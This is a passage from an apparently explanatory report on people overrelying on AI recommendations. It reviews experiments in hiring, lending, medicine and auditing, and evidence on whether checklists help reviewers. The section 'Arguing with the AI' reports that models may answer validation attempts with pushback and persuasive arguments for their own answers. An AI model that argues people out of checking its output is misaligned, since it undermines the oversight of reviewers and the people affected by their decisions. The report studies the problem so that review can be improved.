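2. For the first 20 candidates, participants saw only education and experience, like the AI.
3. For the next 20, they also saw personality fit, and the researchers told them explicitly that the AI did not have it.
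4. For every candidate, participants recorded their own decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision, including the initial ones.

One group saw a message that the AI was thinking but none of its reasoning. A second saw a brief version of the reasoning, and a third saw a longer version with three lines of reasoning that reached the same recommendation.

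| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, first 20 candidates | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, next 20 | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy between the two halves, in points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

People in every group used the personality ratings, and their accuracy rose. Those who saw reasoning disagreed with the AI less, although they knew what information it lacked. Brief and extensive reasoning had about the same effect on agreement.

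The accuracy gain may have been smaller for people who saw the AI's reasoning partly because they started higher. Chen and colleagues say that reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first half, when the AI was the better judge. The agreement figures for the second half are firmer evidence of overreliance, because the researchers had set up the task so that people with the personality ratings could outperform the AI.

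The effect was also only about four points of agreement, in a game with a known formula and players who were not recruiters. Professionals might trust their own knowledge more, but the researchers point out that they might also defer more easily to reasoning written in the jargon of their field. The effect should still worry organisations because it appeared even though everyone had already committed to an answer, which is a common remedy for overreliance ("Do checklists and similar routines help people review AI output?").

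### Where readers look, and what they find

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking to study how people considered AI suggestions for a shift plan. When explanations were shown, people looked more at the explanation and less at the plan they had to decide on. The equivalent for a loan officer would be spending more time on the AI's rationale and less on the applicant's debts. People liked the explanations, and some said the explanations made them more willing to act, but they did not significantly change how many suggestions people accepted or how confident people were.

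The form of the reasoning also matters. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six ways of laying out a model's reasoning, using 27 arithmetic, factual and logic problems that OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six formats. The researchers planted a single error in some of the solutions, either a wrong calculation or a false premise. Fifty people recruited in university classes then looked for errors without knowing which solutions had one. A *false alarm* is a reviewer's objection to sound reasoning.

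| What the reader saw | Preferred overall by | False alarms on correct solutions | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| A direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| The majority answer from several attempts, with one attempt's reasoning | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
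| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

The most popular format, a plan followed by its execution, was among the worst for finding errors. A plan may reassure readers by showing an orderly approach, even though the mistake is in one line of the execution. Plain steps did best on both measures.

People were partly right about what helped them. Those who named a best format for locating errors most often chose the series of smaller problems, and readers of that format located nine in ten errors. Its weakness was false alarms, which waste a business's time and can lead it to overturn a sound decision.

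The study is small, so some of the gaps in the table are weaker evidence than they look. False-alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% would result from 2 mistakes in 26 solutions and 5 in 24, a difference that could easily be chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the gap in locating errors (95.5% against 57.1%). Lim and colleagues also note that the formats differed in length and wording, so layout may not account for all of the differences.

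The researchers also asked participants which step led most directly to the answer, then measured how far the participants agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The scores ran from 0.11 to 0.37. Different officers would therefore check different lines if a checklist item said "check the key step". The loan checklist avoids this by naming the figure to recompute and the record to open.

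To choose a layout for its AI's reasons, a lender can plant known errors in old files and count how many of them the officers find with each layout ("How can an organisation find out whether its checklist works?"). It shouldn't rely on asking officers which layout they like.

### Leaving the explanation unopened

In an experiment on lending, many people preferred not to look at an AI's reasons. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, had participants act as loan officers and decide whether to approve real $10,000 loans from a private US lender. The AI predicted each borrower's risk of default, and participants could also see an explanation of the prediction.

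Some explanations showed that the AI had marked borrowers down for being non-White or female. Participants who learned this were more likely to override the recommendation, even though following it would have made more money. But when participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the AI's predictions and avoided the explanations.

Two variations suggest that participants avoided the explanations because reading them could expose a conflict between their bonus and their conscience, and not simply to save effort. The avoidance faded when Chan presented the explanations as purely financial, and also when he hid the borrowers' demographics. Both changes removed the threat of exposing that conflict, but reading still took effort. Chan calls the behaviour wilful ignorance.

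In a further experiment, participants neglected explanations for a less blameworthy reason. They undervalued them even when an explanation would have complemented their private information and made their decisions more accurate. To see an explanation's value, a person has to imagine what it might contain and how each possibility would change the decision, and Chan found that people were poor at this. For instance, an officer who already suspects that an applicant's main customer is in trouble may not realise how useful it would be to know whether the AI has counted that customer's orders as secure income.

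The experiment is probably better evidence about incentives than about written reasoning, because its explanations exposed a factor that moved the prediction, and a language model's rationale may omit such a factor. But the incentives are realistic, since lenders do reward staff for loans that perform. Infobae's *Los empleados no están cuestionando lo suficiente los consejos de la IA* (2026), a Spanish version of a *Harvard Business Review* article, reports Chan's advice that companies train staff to review and document explanations and align their incentives with doing so. He describes merely making explanations available as tick-box transparency. Whether paying reviewers for vigilance works is a separate question, covered in "How can an organisation find out whether its checklist works?"

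Noticing a sensitive factor in an AI's explanation doesn't guarantee a better decision. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override an AI when its explanation highlighted gender rather than factors relevant to the task. They reasonably suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others. People were reacting to the mention of gender, so an explanation that omits it gives them nothing to react to, no matter how much gender affects the AI's recommendations.

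### Arguing with the AI

A reviewer who doubts a figure will often ask the AI about it. Asking a colleague works fairly well, because a person who can't defend a number usually hesitates or goes back to check. A language model's reply is harder to interpret. According to a summary by the Harvard Business School AI Institute, *Persuasion Bombing* found that when professionals try to validate a model's output, the model may respond with pushback and arguments for accepting its answer. Questioning it harder can make validation more difficult.

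Suppose the officer in the loan case asks, "Are you sure that coverage is only 1.05?" The AI could repeat its division and the policy's minimum, then add a paragraph on why lenders care about coverage. Every sentence would be true, but the officer would become more confident in the wrong figure.

A model's good defence of a figure is weak evidence that the figure is right, as the study of moral dilemmas by Henselmans and colleagues suggested. Backing down is not much better evidence that the figure is wrong, since a model may abandon a correct figure because a user objected.

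The wording of the question matters too. An officer who asks "Which debts did you include in the payments of 60,000?" can get a list to compare with the file, whereas the model can answer "Are you sure?" with reassurance whether or not its reasoning is right. Giving the review to a second model raises other problems (see "Can another AI apply the checklist?").

### When checking is cheap

Explanations sometimes help. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about how far one party should trust another, with and without a language model's step-by-step explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. The study was small, and an average gain can't show how the volunteers did when an explanation was wrong. If most explanations were right, people could have gained by believing all of them, as in the invented loan figures.

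Older research addresses more generally when explanations help. The subtitle of Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) says explanations "rarely enable complementary performance", meaning that a person and an AI together seldom do better than either would alone. Fok and Weld argue, as Lim and colleagues put it, that an explanation helps only if it lets the user verify the answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues added in 2023 that people will verify only when the effort is low enough.

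Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an earlier experiment on reading comprehension. Participants could check the AI's work by doing the task themselves or by examining its summary and explanation. Vasconcelos says both options were equally hard, so it was unsurprising that people just accepted the AI's answer. On this view, overreliance is partly a sensible response to the effort of checking, and an explanation reduces it when checking the explanation is easier than doing the task.

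The 2024 draft of the MIT Solve experiment fits this account. Rationales made evaluators more likely to follow the AI on subjective criteria but not on objective ones, where they could look for the relevant fact in the proposal. When the AI recommended failing a proposal on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked more on its recommendation overrode it more often, especially if it came with a rationale. The clicking may not have caused the overrides, though, because someone who already doubts a recommendation will probably explore it more.

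Cohen and colleagues' research shows how easily the case against explanations can be overstated. The SmarterArticles blog post *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) compares two versions of their paper. The first, *The Persuasion Paradox*, claimed that fluent explanations systematically increase confidence and reliance. People caught 16.2% of the AI's mistakes when it explained itself and 37.5% when it gave only the estimated probability that its answer was right.

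In August 2026, the researchers revised the paper and dropped the word "persuasion". They kept the two percentages but reported that the differences among the four kinds of support they had tested were not statistically significant (p = .055). They concluded in the abstract that "no single support strategy is universally effective". The p-value only just misses the usual 5% threshold, so the result is weak evidence of a difference rather than evidence that there is none, and it doesn't justify a general rule that a probability alone works better than an explanation.

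In an August study in *Nature Medicine*, reported by DHInsights (2026), primary-care doctors and lay people diagnosed skin lesions from images with different kinds of AI help. Adding explanations to the AI's prediction could do more harm than good in some situations.

If the effort of checking is what matters, a lender might replace the AI's rationale with passages from the loan file. An officer can compare a quoted figure with its source in seconds but needs longer to test a paragraph of argument. However, quoted passages make only this kind of check easier. In the loan case, a quotation showing payments of 60,000 would have confirmed the AI's figure without revealing that one of the debts was about to end.

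## Do checklists improve expert review where no AI is involved?

A checklist item can prompt the officer to look for the debt that a quoted passage leaves out. Auditors, surgeons, other doctors and intelligence analysts used checklists and similar routines to catch what they might otherwise miss long before language models existed, and researchers have tested whether these help.

The results are easier to interpret if three outcomes are kept separate: whether reviewers use the checklist, whether using it leads them to look at anything they would otherwise have missed, and whether that improves the decision. A loan officer could fill in the coverage line without opening the list of debts, or open the list, notice the old loan and still refuse the new one.

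### Fraud checklists in auditing

Auditing is the closest business case, because auditors also use documents to judge other people's claims. When they plan an audit, they estimate the risk that managers have deliberately misstated the accounts. Audit firms often give them a list of warning signs, such as heavy debt or bonuses tied to ambitious sales targets. Auditors tick the signs they find and then rate the overall risk.

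In 1989, Karen Pincus gave some auditors a red-flag questionnaire and let others work without one. Wood reports in *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect* that the questionnaire made no significant difference when there was no fraud, but when the accounts were fraudulent, auditors who used the questionnaire rated the risk lower than those without it.

Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, found the same pattern with 69 auditors and a real fraud from a US Securities and Exchange Commission enforcement case. Auditors with a standard risk checklist rated the risk lower than auditors without one. The researchers also gave some of the auditors a standard audit program, a ready-made list of procedures for gathering evidence. Those auditors designed less effective plans for finding the fraud, judged against a benchmark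 that a panel of experts had approved, and were no more willing than the others to consult a fraud specialist.

A low risk rating matters less than it may seem, because auditors in this experiment who rated the risk higher did not plan more effective procedures. But they were more inclined to call in a specialist. If the checklist did harm by lowering ratings, it was probably by making auditors less likely to get that help.

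Other audit studies are more favourable. *Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments* (van Rinsum, Maas and Stolker, 2013) cites one in which a checklist that helped auditors recall what they knew improved their probability estimates, and another in which auditors with a questionnaire about a client's internal controls found more weaknesses. In a third, having to think about the harm that could follow from approving the accounts made auditors more willing to demand a write-down of obsolete stock against the client's wishes. So the poor results concern one kind of list, a set of general warning signs that auditors must turn into a single rating of fraud risk.

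### How a list of warning signs can reassure

Psychologists use the term *dilution* for the tendency of irrelevant facts to weaken the effect of relevant ones. Wood suspected that red-flag lists make dilution worse. A red-flag list in effect describes a fraudulent company, and an auditor who compares a client with that description may count every fact that doesn't match as a good sign, including facts that have nothing to do with fraud.

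To test this, Wood asked 140 senior auditors from the largest accounting firms to rate the likelihood of fraud at an invented textbook publisher, from 0 (much lower than normal) to 9 (much higher). In the high-risk version, managers' pay depended on aggressive sales goals and the chief executive's family held four of the seven board seats. In the low-risk version, managers earned fixed salaries and six of the seven directors came from outside. Half of the auditors also read six irrelevant facts, such as the company's work on recycling its by-products. Half completed a checklist of red flags.

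| Case and evidence | With checklist | Without checklist |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, relevant facts only | 7.00 | 6.07 |
| High risk, irrelevant facts added | 6.50 | 6.60 |
| Low risk, relevant facts only | 5.58 | 5.61 |
| Low risk, irrelevant facts added | 4.82 | 5.37 |

Averaged over the two cases, the irrelevant facts lowered checklist users' ratings by 0.63 points and raised everyone else's by 0.15. Yet when Wood asked the auditors directly, they rated nearly all of those facts as irrelevant to fraud.

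The table doesn't clearly support Wood's conclusion that the checklist impaired judgment even in the high-risk case. When given only relevant facts, checklist users rated the dangerous company almost a point higher than the others did, which is arguably the better answer. When irrelevant facts were added, the two groups' ratings were about the same (6.50 against 6.60). The main comparison is also statistically weak, because its p-value of 0.04 comes from a one-tailed test and would be 0.08 in the more usual two-tailed test. Still, real files are full of irrelevant facts, so a checklist whose benefit disappears when they are present is not much use to an auditor.

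Pincus had offered two other explanations. Auditors with a list may consider fewer relevant facts because they stop at the end of the list. Or they may weigh good, neutral and bad signs evenly, while auditors without a list concentrate on the bad signs, which is the better habit when looking for fraud. Research on automated aids describes a related fault, the *error of omission*, in which people overlook a problem because the aid did not prompt them to look for it. A loan officer could miss a lawsuit this way if lawsuits aren't on the checklist.

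A completed list can also make people feel they have done the checking. Van Rinsum and colleagues gave 55 auditors at a large Dutch firm two cases of aggressive accounting. In one, a company wrote down a patent to hold back profit for later years. In the other, it recorded income from a construction contract early. Neither treatment openly broke the rules. About half of the auditors first completed a disclosure checklist, which asks whether the accounts contain each item of information the standards require. The answers have no bearing on whether the accounting is sound.

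On an eleven-point scale, auditors who completed the checklist rated the acceptability of the patent treatment at 6.22, while those without it rated it at 4.21. For the construction contract, the ratings were 5.78 and 4.21. The effect was larger when the auditors believed that the company's managers, rather than an independent committee, had hired them. Van Rinsum and colleagues suggest that a satisfactory checklist gives an auditor a respectable reason to reach the opinion the client wants.

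The researchers had written the cases so that the accounts contained every relevant item, but the auditors still marked an average of 2.15 of the 14 items in the first case, and 2.78 of the 11 in the second, as missing. Those who marked more items as missing were no stricter about the accounting. This suggests that going through the list softened their judgment more than their findings did, although with so few auditors the study could have missed a weak link between items marked missing and strictness. Because the cases had no correct answer, the experiment shows that the checklist made auditors more lenient but can't show whether it made them wrong.

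The loan checklist has the same weakness. An officer who has just matched the registration number, the accounting year and the months of trading may feel the file is in order, even though none of those checks tests whether the old loan belongs in the payments figure.

### Is poor design to blame?

Boritz and Timoshenko (2014), in *On the Use of Checklists in Auditing*, argue that these experiments are a poor guide to checklists in general. They point out that much of the criticism concerns generic lists whose answers each auditor combines by personal judgment. After reviewing research from auditing and other fields, they propose tailoring the list to the client and the task, and using a formal model, rather than the auditor's overall impression, to combine the answers.

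In the simplest formal model, each warning sign earns points, and a file that scores above a set limit goes to a specialist. An irrelevant fact, such as the company's recycling programme, earns no points, so it can't dilute the warning signs. Wood similarly suggests that the aid itself should calculate the first risk rating from the auditor's answers. But a formula also ignores relevant facts that aren't on its list, so someone must still be able to stop the process and raise them.

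Some evidence supports this view, though Boritz and Timoshenko reviewed existing studies and did not run a new one. In a 1997 experiment by Eining, Jones and Loebbecke, which van Rinsum and colleagues describe, auditors with a plain checklist were no better at assessing the probability of management fraud than auditors without one. Auditors with a more advanced expert system, software that guides the user through a problem, were better at telling fraudulent cases from honest ones. The doctoral dissertation *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations* tested a different improvement, which required auditors to link the information in a case to what the client's managers were trying to achieve. These auditors identified more of the relevant fraud risks, and auditors who found more relevant risks then chose more relevant audit procedures.

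Poor fit doesn't explain everything. The disclosure checklists in the Dutch experiment came from one in actual use, with items chosen to match each accounting treatment. They still made auditors more lenient, apparently because finding that the information was there made the accounting seem more acceptable. Customising the items can't remove that risk. It may help if the checklist also asks whether the accounting is acceptable, and requires separate evidence for that answer, so that nobody has to infer it from the disclosure.

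Even a well-designed checklist doesn't help if reviewers don't use it. In *Identifying Auditor Stopping Rules in Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, White and Harding asked 20 experienced auditors to think aloud while they searched 89 documents about a wine producer for significant risks. Some of the auditors received a generic 20-item checklist, with a reference to the relevant document for each item, and could choose whether to use it. Most ignored it, and a few used it as a final review. On average, the auditors found fewer than half of the seven significant risks, so they had room to improve.

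Reviewers can also rely too heavily on a checklist. White and Harding cite a 1997 study by Glover, Prawitt and Spilker in which auditors did this even though they knew the checklist was inaccurate. Making a checklist compulsory may simply lead reviewers who would have neglected it to use it mechanically.

### Two studies of the same surgical checklist

The best-known successful checklist is the World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist. It has 19 items, which the surgical team goes through aloud at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include confirming the patient's identity and the site of the operation, giving antibiotics in time and counting the sponges.

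In 2009, Haynes and colleagues reported on the introduction of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries. Five years later, Urbach and colleagues studied 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the provincial government had required hospitals to publish how often they used a surgical checklist. Both papers appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a review of 13 studies, lists the Ontario study as the largest.

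| | Eight hospitals (2009) | Ontario (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before; after | 3,733; 3,955 | 109,341; 106,360 |
| Deaths before; after | 1.5%; 0.8% | 0.71%; 0.65% |
| Complications before; after | 11.0%; 7.0% | 3.86%; 3.82% |

The first study found that deaths fell by almost half, and the second, in Ontario, found no significant change. After adjusting for differences between patients, Urbach and colleagues estimated that the odds of death after hospitals adopted the checklist were 0.91 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03. The checklist may have prevented up to a fifth of deaths in Ontario, or none, but the study was large enough to rule out a reduction close to half.

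The study designs probably explain part of the difference. Both studies compared results before and after the checklist was introduced, with no control group, so any other improvement over the same period would be credited to the checklist. The 2009 study also recorded few deaths, roughly 56 before the checklist and 32 after. At its four sites in richer countries, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be due to chance. Ontario is more like those sites than the ones in poorer countries, where death rates were higher and there was more room for improvement.

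How people used the checklist may matter as much. In the eight hospitals, local leaders introduced it to their teams with training, and researchers recorded what the teams did. The share of patients for whom teams completed all six tracked safety steps rose from 34.2% to 56.7%. Ontario's hospitals reported almost universal use, but nobody observed whether teams stopped to confirm the site of the operation or a nurse ticked the boxes afterwards. There is therefore good evidence about reported use and deaths in Ontario, but almost none about what changed in the operating room.

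A trial with a stronger design found a benefit, at least for complications. The trial, published by Haugen and colleagues in 2015, introduced the checklist to five surgical specialties in two Norwegian hospitals. The specialties started one after another in random order, and those still waiting served as a comparison. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but that drop could be due to chance. Such trials are uncommon, and the review of 13 studies includes only before-and-after comparisons and studies that followed patients without assigning hospitals or teams at random.

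The checklist may also improve only the outcomes it targets. *The Creation of a Pediatric Surgical Checklist for Adult Providers* reports that the checklist improves targeted outcomes, such as surgical site infections, but not deep vein thrombosis, a type of blood clot it doesn't target. This is weak evidence because the paper summarises other people's work. If the finding is right, a general improvement in care is a less likely explanation for the successes, since that should have reduced blood clots too.

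Emergency checklists have given clearer results, because researchers can stage the same emergency with and without a checklist. In 2013, Arriaga and colleagues put 17 operating-room teams through 106 simulated crises, such as severe bleeding or cardiac arrest. Teams missed 6% of the critical steps when they had a checklist for the crisis and 23% when they worked from memory. In most of these situations the teams already knew what to do, and the checklist helped them remember it under pressure, whereas a loan refusal seldom goes wrong because the reviewer forgot a known step under pressure.

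### Lists of diagnoses and reminders about bias

Diagnosis is closer to the officer's task, because a doctor has to reach a judgment from incomplete evidence. Doctors have tried two kinds of diagnostic checklist. A *content list* gives the possibilities for a particular problem, such as the conditions that can cause chest pain. A *general reminder* contains questions that apply to any patient, such as "What else could this be?" or "Have I been influenced by a recent case?" A company may face a similar choice between a list written for equipment loans and a list of thinking errors for all its decisions.

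In a 2013 study of medical students, Shimizu, Matsumoto and Tokuda compared a list of possible diagnoses with a general checklist about bias. On difficult cases, students diagnosed more patients correctly with the list than by intuition alone. The bias checklist did not produce this improvement.

General reminders have done poorly with practising doctors too. In a 2019 randomised trial, O'Sullivan and Schofield tested one that asked doctors how sure they were, what information they lacked and whether the opposite might be true. It did not reduce their errors. One likely reason is that a doctor who has overlooked a disease can honestly answer yes to "Have I considered everything?"

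A content list can help only if it contains the answer. In 2021, Kämmer and colleagues randomly assigned 90 advanced medical students to different kinds of help with six computer-based patients. Some saw a list of 17 possible diagnoses for the patient's main complaint, but the researchers left the correct one off for half of the cases. Students got 49% of cases right without a list, 75% with a list that included the correct diagnosis, and 43% with a list that omitted it. The drop from 49% to 43% was small enough to be due to chance.

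The lists did not change which tests the students ordered, or how many. The improvement probably came from seeing the name of a disease they would otherwise have missed. Students with lists also took about four minutes per case rather than three. Another group had to write down their own alternatives, which did less for their accuracy than a list that included the right answer.

The evidence for preferring content checklists to general advice is limited. A 2022 review by Staal and colleagues pooled experiments on many kinds of reasoning aid for doctors and students, and found a small average improvement in accuracy. The features it examined included whether an aid gave content or general advice, but it could not identify any that made some aids work better than others. Direct comparisons favour content checklists, but they are few and mostly involve students. They are still enough for a lender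 to prefer "Which debts will the new loan repay?" to "Have you considered alternative explanations?"

### Intelligence analysts and job interviews

Intelligence analysts have a more elaborate routine for judging written evidence. Richards Heuer, an analyst at the US Central Intelligence Agency, developed *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* to counter confirmation bias, the habit of seeking and favouring evidence for what one already believes. The analyst lists possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. The analyst keeps the explanation with the least evidence against it, which is not always the one with the most evidence for it.

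The method is sensible, but agencies taught it for decades with little testing. In 2018, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami reported an experiment in which one group of analysts judged probabilities using the method, which they had just learned, while others from the same cohort worked as they liked. The group using the method was better at judging how useful each piece of information was, but its final probabilities were slightly less accurate.

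In a related paper in 2019, Dhami, Belton and Mandel described what 50 analysts wrote down as they worked. Those who had learned the method did not follow all of its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and there were signs that it made judgments less consistent. A routine can therefore change what experts pay attention to without improving their conclusions, because analysts have no rule for turning a completed table into a probability.

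Correcting and combining the analysts' judgments arithmetically worked much better in the 2018 experiment. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaged the judgments of several analysts, which cut the average error by 61%. This supports Boritz and Timoshenko's advice to combine answers by a formal rule, though this calculation combined several people's judgments rather than the answers on one person's checklist.

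Hiring provides the largest body of evidence for structure. In a *structured interview*, the employer derives the questions from the job, asks every candidate the same ones and scores each answer on a set scale. In an unstructured interview, the conversation goes where it likes and the interviewer forms an impression. In 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues re-examined decades of research and estimated that scores from structured interviews have an average correlation of 0.42 with later job performance. For unstructured interviews the figure is 0.19. (A correlation of 0 would mean that the interview predicts nothing, and 1 that it predicts performance perfectly.)

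If scores and performance follow the usual bell curve, these figures mean that the higher scorer of two candidates in a structured interview will be the better worker about 64% of the time. For an unstructured interview it is about 56%, not far above a coin toss. Structure helps a good deal, but the higher scorer will still be the worse worker about 36% of the time.

A widely quoted 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter estimated correlations with job performance of 0.51 for structured interviews and 0.38 for unstructured ones. Sackett and colleagues argue that such estimates were too high because researchers overcorrected for the fact that employers see the later performance of only the people they hired. Their new estimates are lower for both kinds of interview, but still higher for structured interviews than for unstructured ones.

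A structured interview fixes the questions, the evidence and the scoring, so its success can't be credited to the list of questions alone. The scoring probably matters a great deal. In 2013, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues reviewed studies in which experts and formulas used the same information about job candidates. Formulas predicted job performance more than 50% better than experts who combined the information in their heads.

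### When checklists have worked

Burian, Clebone and Dismukes (2018), in *More than a tick box*, call the evidence for checklists in medicine mixed, and it is also mixed in other fields. The results seem less contradictory after considering what people had to do for each checklist.

Checklists have worked best when an item names a specific action or possibility that a competent person might forget, and when acting on it is useful in itself. Examples include giving an antibiotic before an operation and considering a disease on the list. Structured interviews suggest that the answers should also determine the decision by a fixed rule wherever one is available.

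The failures have more varied causes. General warning signs left auditors to form an overall impression, which irrelevant facts could sway. The disclosure checklist gave auditors such a clear answer to a related question that they became more lenient on the one that mattered. Reminders about bias relied on people noticing their own oversights, and a list of diagnoses didn't help when it omitted the right one. Compulsory use is a separate problem, since Ontario reported near-perfect compliance without a clear fall in deaths.

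By this standard, the first four items of the loan checklist are fairly good, since each gives the officer a particular thing to look up and item 2 requires a calculation. In item 7, the officer applies the credit policy to the grounds that remain, and so doesn't have to form an impression of the whole file. Item 6, where the officer must name any grounds the AI did not mention, is the most likely to fail. It is meant to stop the officer from considering only the AI's reasons, but it works only as well as the register it relies on, and a tired officer can answer "none" without looking.

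## Do checklists and similar routines help people review AI output?

Very few researchers have tested a checklist on people reviewing AI output, so it is hard to predict how well officers would use such a list on an AI's recommendations. A good trial would give a checklist to some reviewers but not others and show both groups the same AI recommendations, including some with known errors. One radiography study of a checklist used with AI had no comparison group and included no AI errors.

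Other experiments tested different routines, such as making people decide before they see the AI's answer. A checklist can include steps like these, but a good or bad result for one step doesn't show whether checklists help.

### Fourteen radiographers

McLaughlin, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *An evaluation of a checklist in musculoskeletal radiographic image interpretation*, asked 14 radiographers to diagnose five patients from X-rays of bones and joints. An AI system marked the areas of each image that it had focused on. The radiographers then read the same five examinations again, with the same AI help and a checklist that took them through the soft tissues, the bones and joints, normal variations that can look like injuries, and the AI's output.

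The radiographers got 51 of 70 diagnoses right without the checklist and 47 with it. Eleven had the same score both times, three did worse and nobody did better. Confidence rose for six people and fell for six others, including all three whose scores dropped. Neither accuracy nor confidence changed significantly. The three lower scores are weak evidence of harm, because if the checklist made no difference, all three changed scores would go in the same direction about one time in four.

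Everyone used the checklist on the second reading, and nobody read the images twice without it, so second thoughts or tiredness could also explain the changes. The choice of cases is a bigger problem. The AI was right on only 57% of the clinical images available, so the researchers picked five examinations that it had diagnosed correctly, which left the radiographers no AI errors to catch. Such a study can show whether a checklist leads people to abandon correct answers, but not whether it helps them catch AI mistakes.

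Nine of the 14 participants said the checklist was more useful than the AI, but only one chose its section about the AI as the most useful part, and 11 said that section most needed improvement. Most of the checklist could also be used to read X-rays without AI. The system provided a marked-up image rather than written reasons, so even a much larger version of this study would provide little evidence about checking a rationale for a loan refusal.

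### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

*Cognitive forcing* procedures make reviewers think for themselves. They come from fields such as medicine, where a doctor may have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied cognitive forcing to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). In one version, people must record their own answer before they see the AI's. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues report in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) that cognitive forcing in the 2021 study significantly reduced overreliance compared with ordinary AI explanations. They add that people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

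A more recent medical trial had a less encouraging result. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then edited its recommendations to make it appear to break down. It was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they classified each sound. The other half classified each sound first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

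Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, and judging before seeing the AI's answer did not prevent the fall. In the last block, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Each sound had only two possible classifications and the AI was always wrong, so those who judged first agreed with its wrong answer 48% of the time, and those who saw its answer first did so 35% of the time.

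The participants who judged before seeing the AI's answer often classified the sound correctly, then switched to a wrong answer when they saw that the AI disagreed. Their unaided answers were no less accurate in the last block than in the first.

The trial is better evidence that judging first failed to help than that it did harm. Across all 40 recordings, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap in the last block is large, but with 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, a gap that size would arise by chance about one time in 11. In that block, the researchers also showed a picture of the sound waves from a different recording than the one played, as an extra clue that the system had failed. The effect of the mismatched pictures therefore can't be separated from the effect of the AI's errors.

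Reviewers also rejected some good advice. In the first block, the AI was right nine times out of ten, so they would have scored 90% by accepting every recommendation, but they scored 81%.

Only six of the 48 participants said afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed a decline.

Some simple arithmetic shows why a sensible person might give way. Suppose a physician working alone is right 80% of the time, and that the physician and the AI make their mistakes independently. Over 1,000 recordings, their disagreements would look like this:

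| | AI is right 96% of the time | AI is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Physician and AI disagree | 224 | 500 |
| AI is right | 192 | 100 |
| Physician is right | 32 | 400 |

A physician who believes the 96% figure should usually defer to the AI, because it would be right in 192 of the 224 disagreements. If the AI's accuracy has fallen to 50%, the same physician should usually keep their own answer. Recording a judgment first exposes the disagreement but doesn't show the physician which accuracy figure applies. Schlicker and colleagues found that participants' confidence in their own answers fell faster than their trust in the AI, which suggests that many blamed themselves. The hiring game run by Chen and colleagues fits this explanation, because reading the AI's reasoning reduced disagreement even though everyone had already committed to an answer.

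Recording first judgments may help the organisation more than the reviewer. In the table, disagreements rise from 22% of recordings to 50%. One physician could easily miss that change, but anyone counting across many files would see it. Schlicker and colleagues likewise suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to detect a failing system. They also suggest that judging first may help preserve diagnostic skill, though it takes longer.

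### Questions about assumptions and evidence

Reviewers can also question the AI's approach instead of comparing answers. Ghosh and colleagues tried this with 214 online participants, who reviewed five pieces of AI writing, including an analysis of product reviews and a news summary. Each piece came with the plan the AI had followed. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the finished draft.

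One group had to choose a step in the plan and say what the AI had assumed there. Another had to name the most important step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. Some participants did both, and others did neither. Everyone then wrote feedback on the draft, and the researchers checked whether the feedback identified the error.

People who answered the question about assumptions gave the most accurate feedback and accepted the fewest flawed drafts. Those who answered the what-if question alone did worst on both measures. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the group that answered no questions. The results therefore don't establish that the question about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance", as the paper's abstract says. False alarms and mental effort did not differ significantly between groups.

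Even the difference between the two questions may reflect who dropped out. The researchers assigned people to groups in rotation, so the groups probably began at about the same size, yet 60 people finished in the group given no questions and only 45 in the group given the question about assumptions. If impatient people were more likely to leave the assumptions group, those who stayed would look unusually careful.

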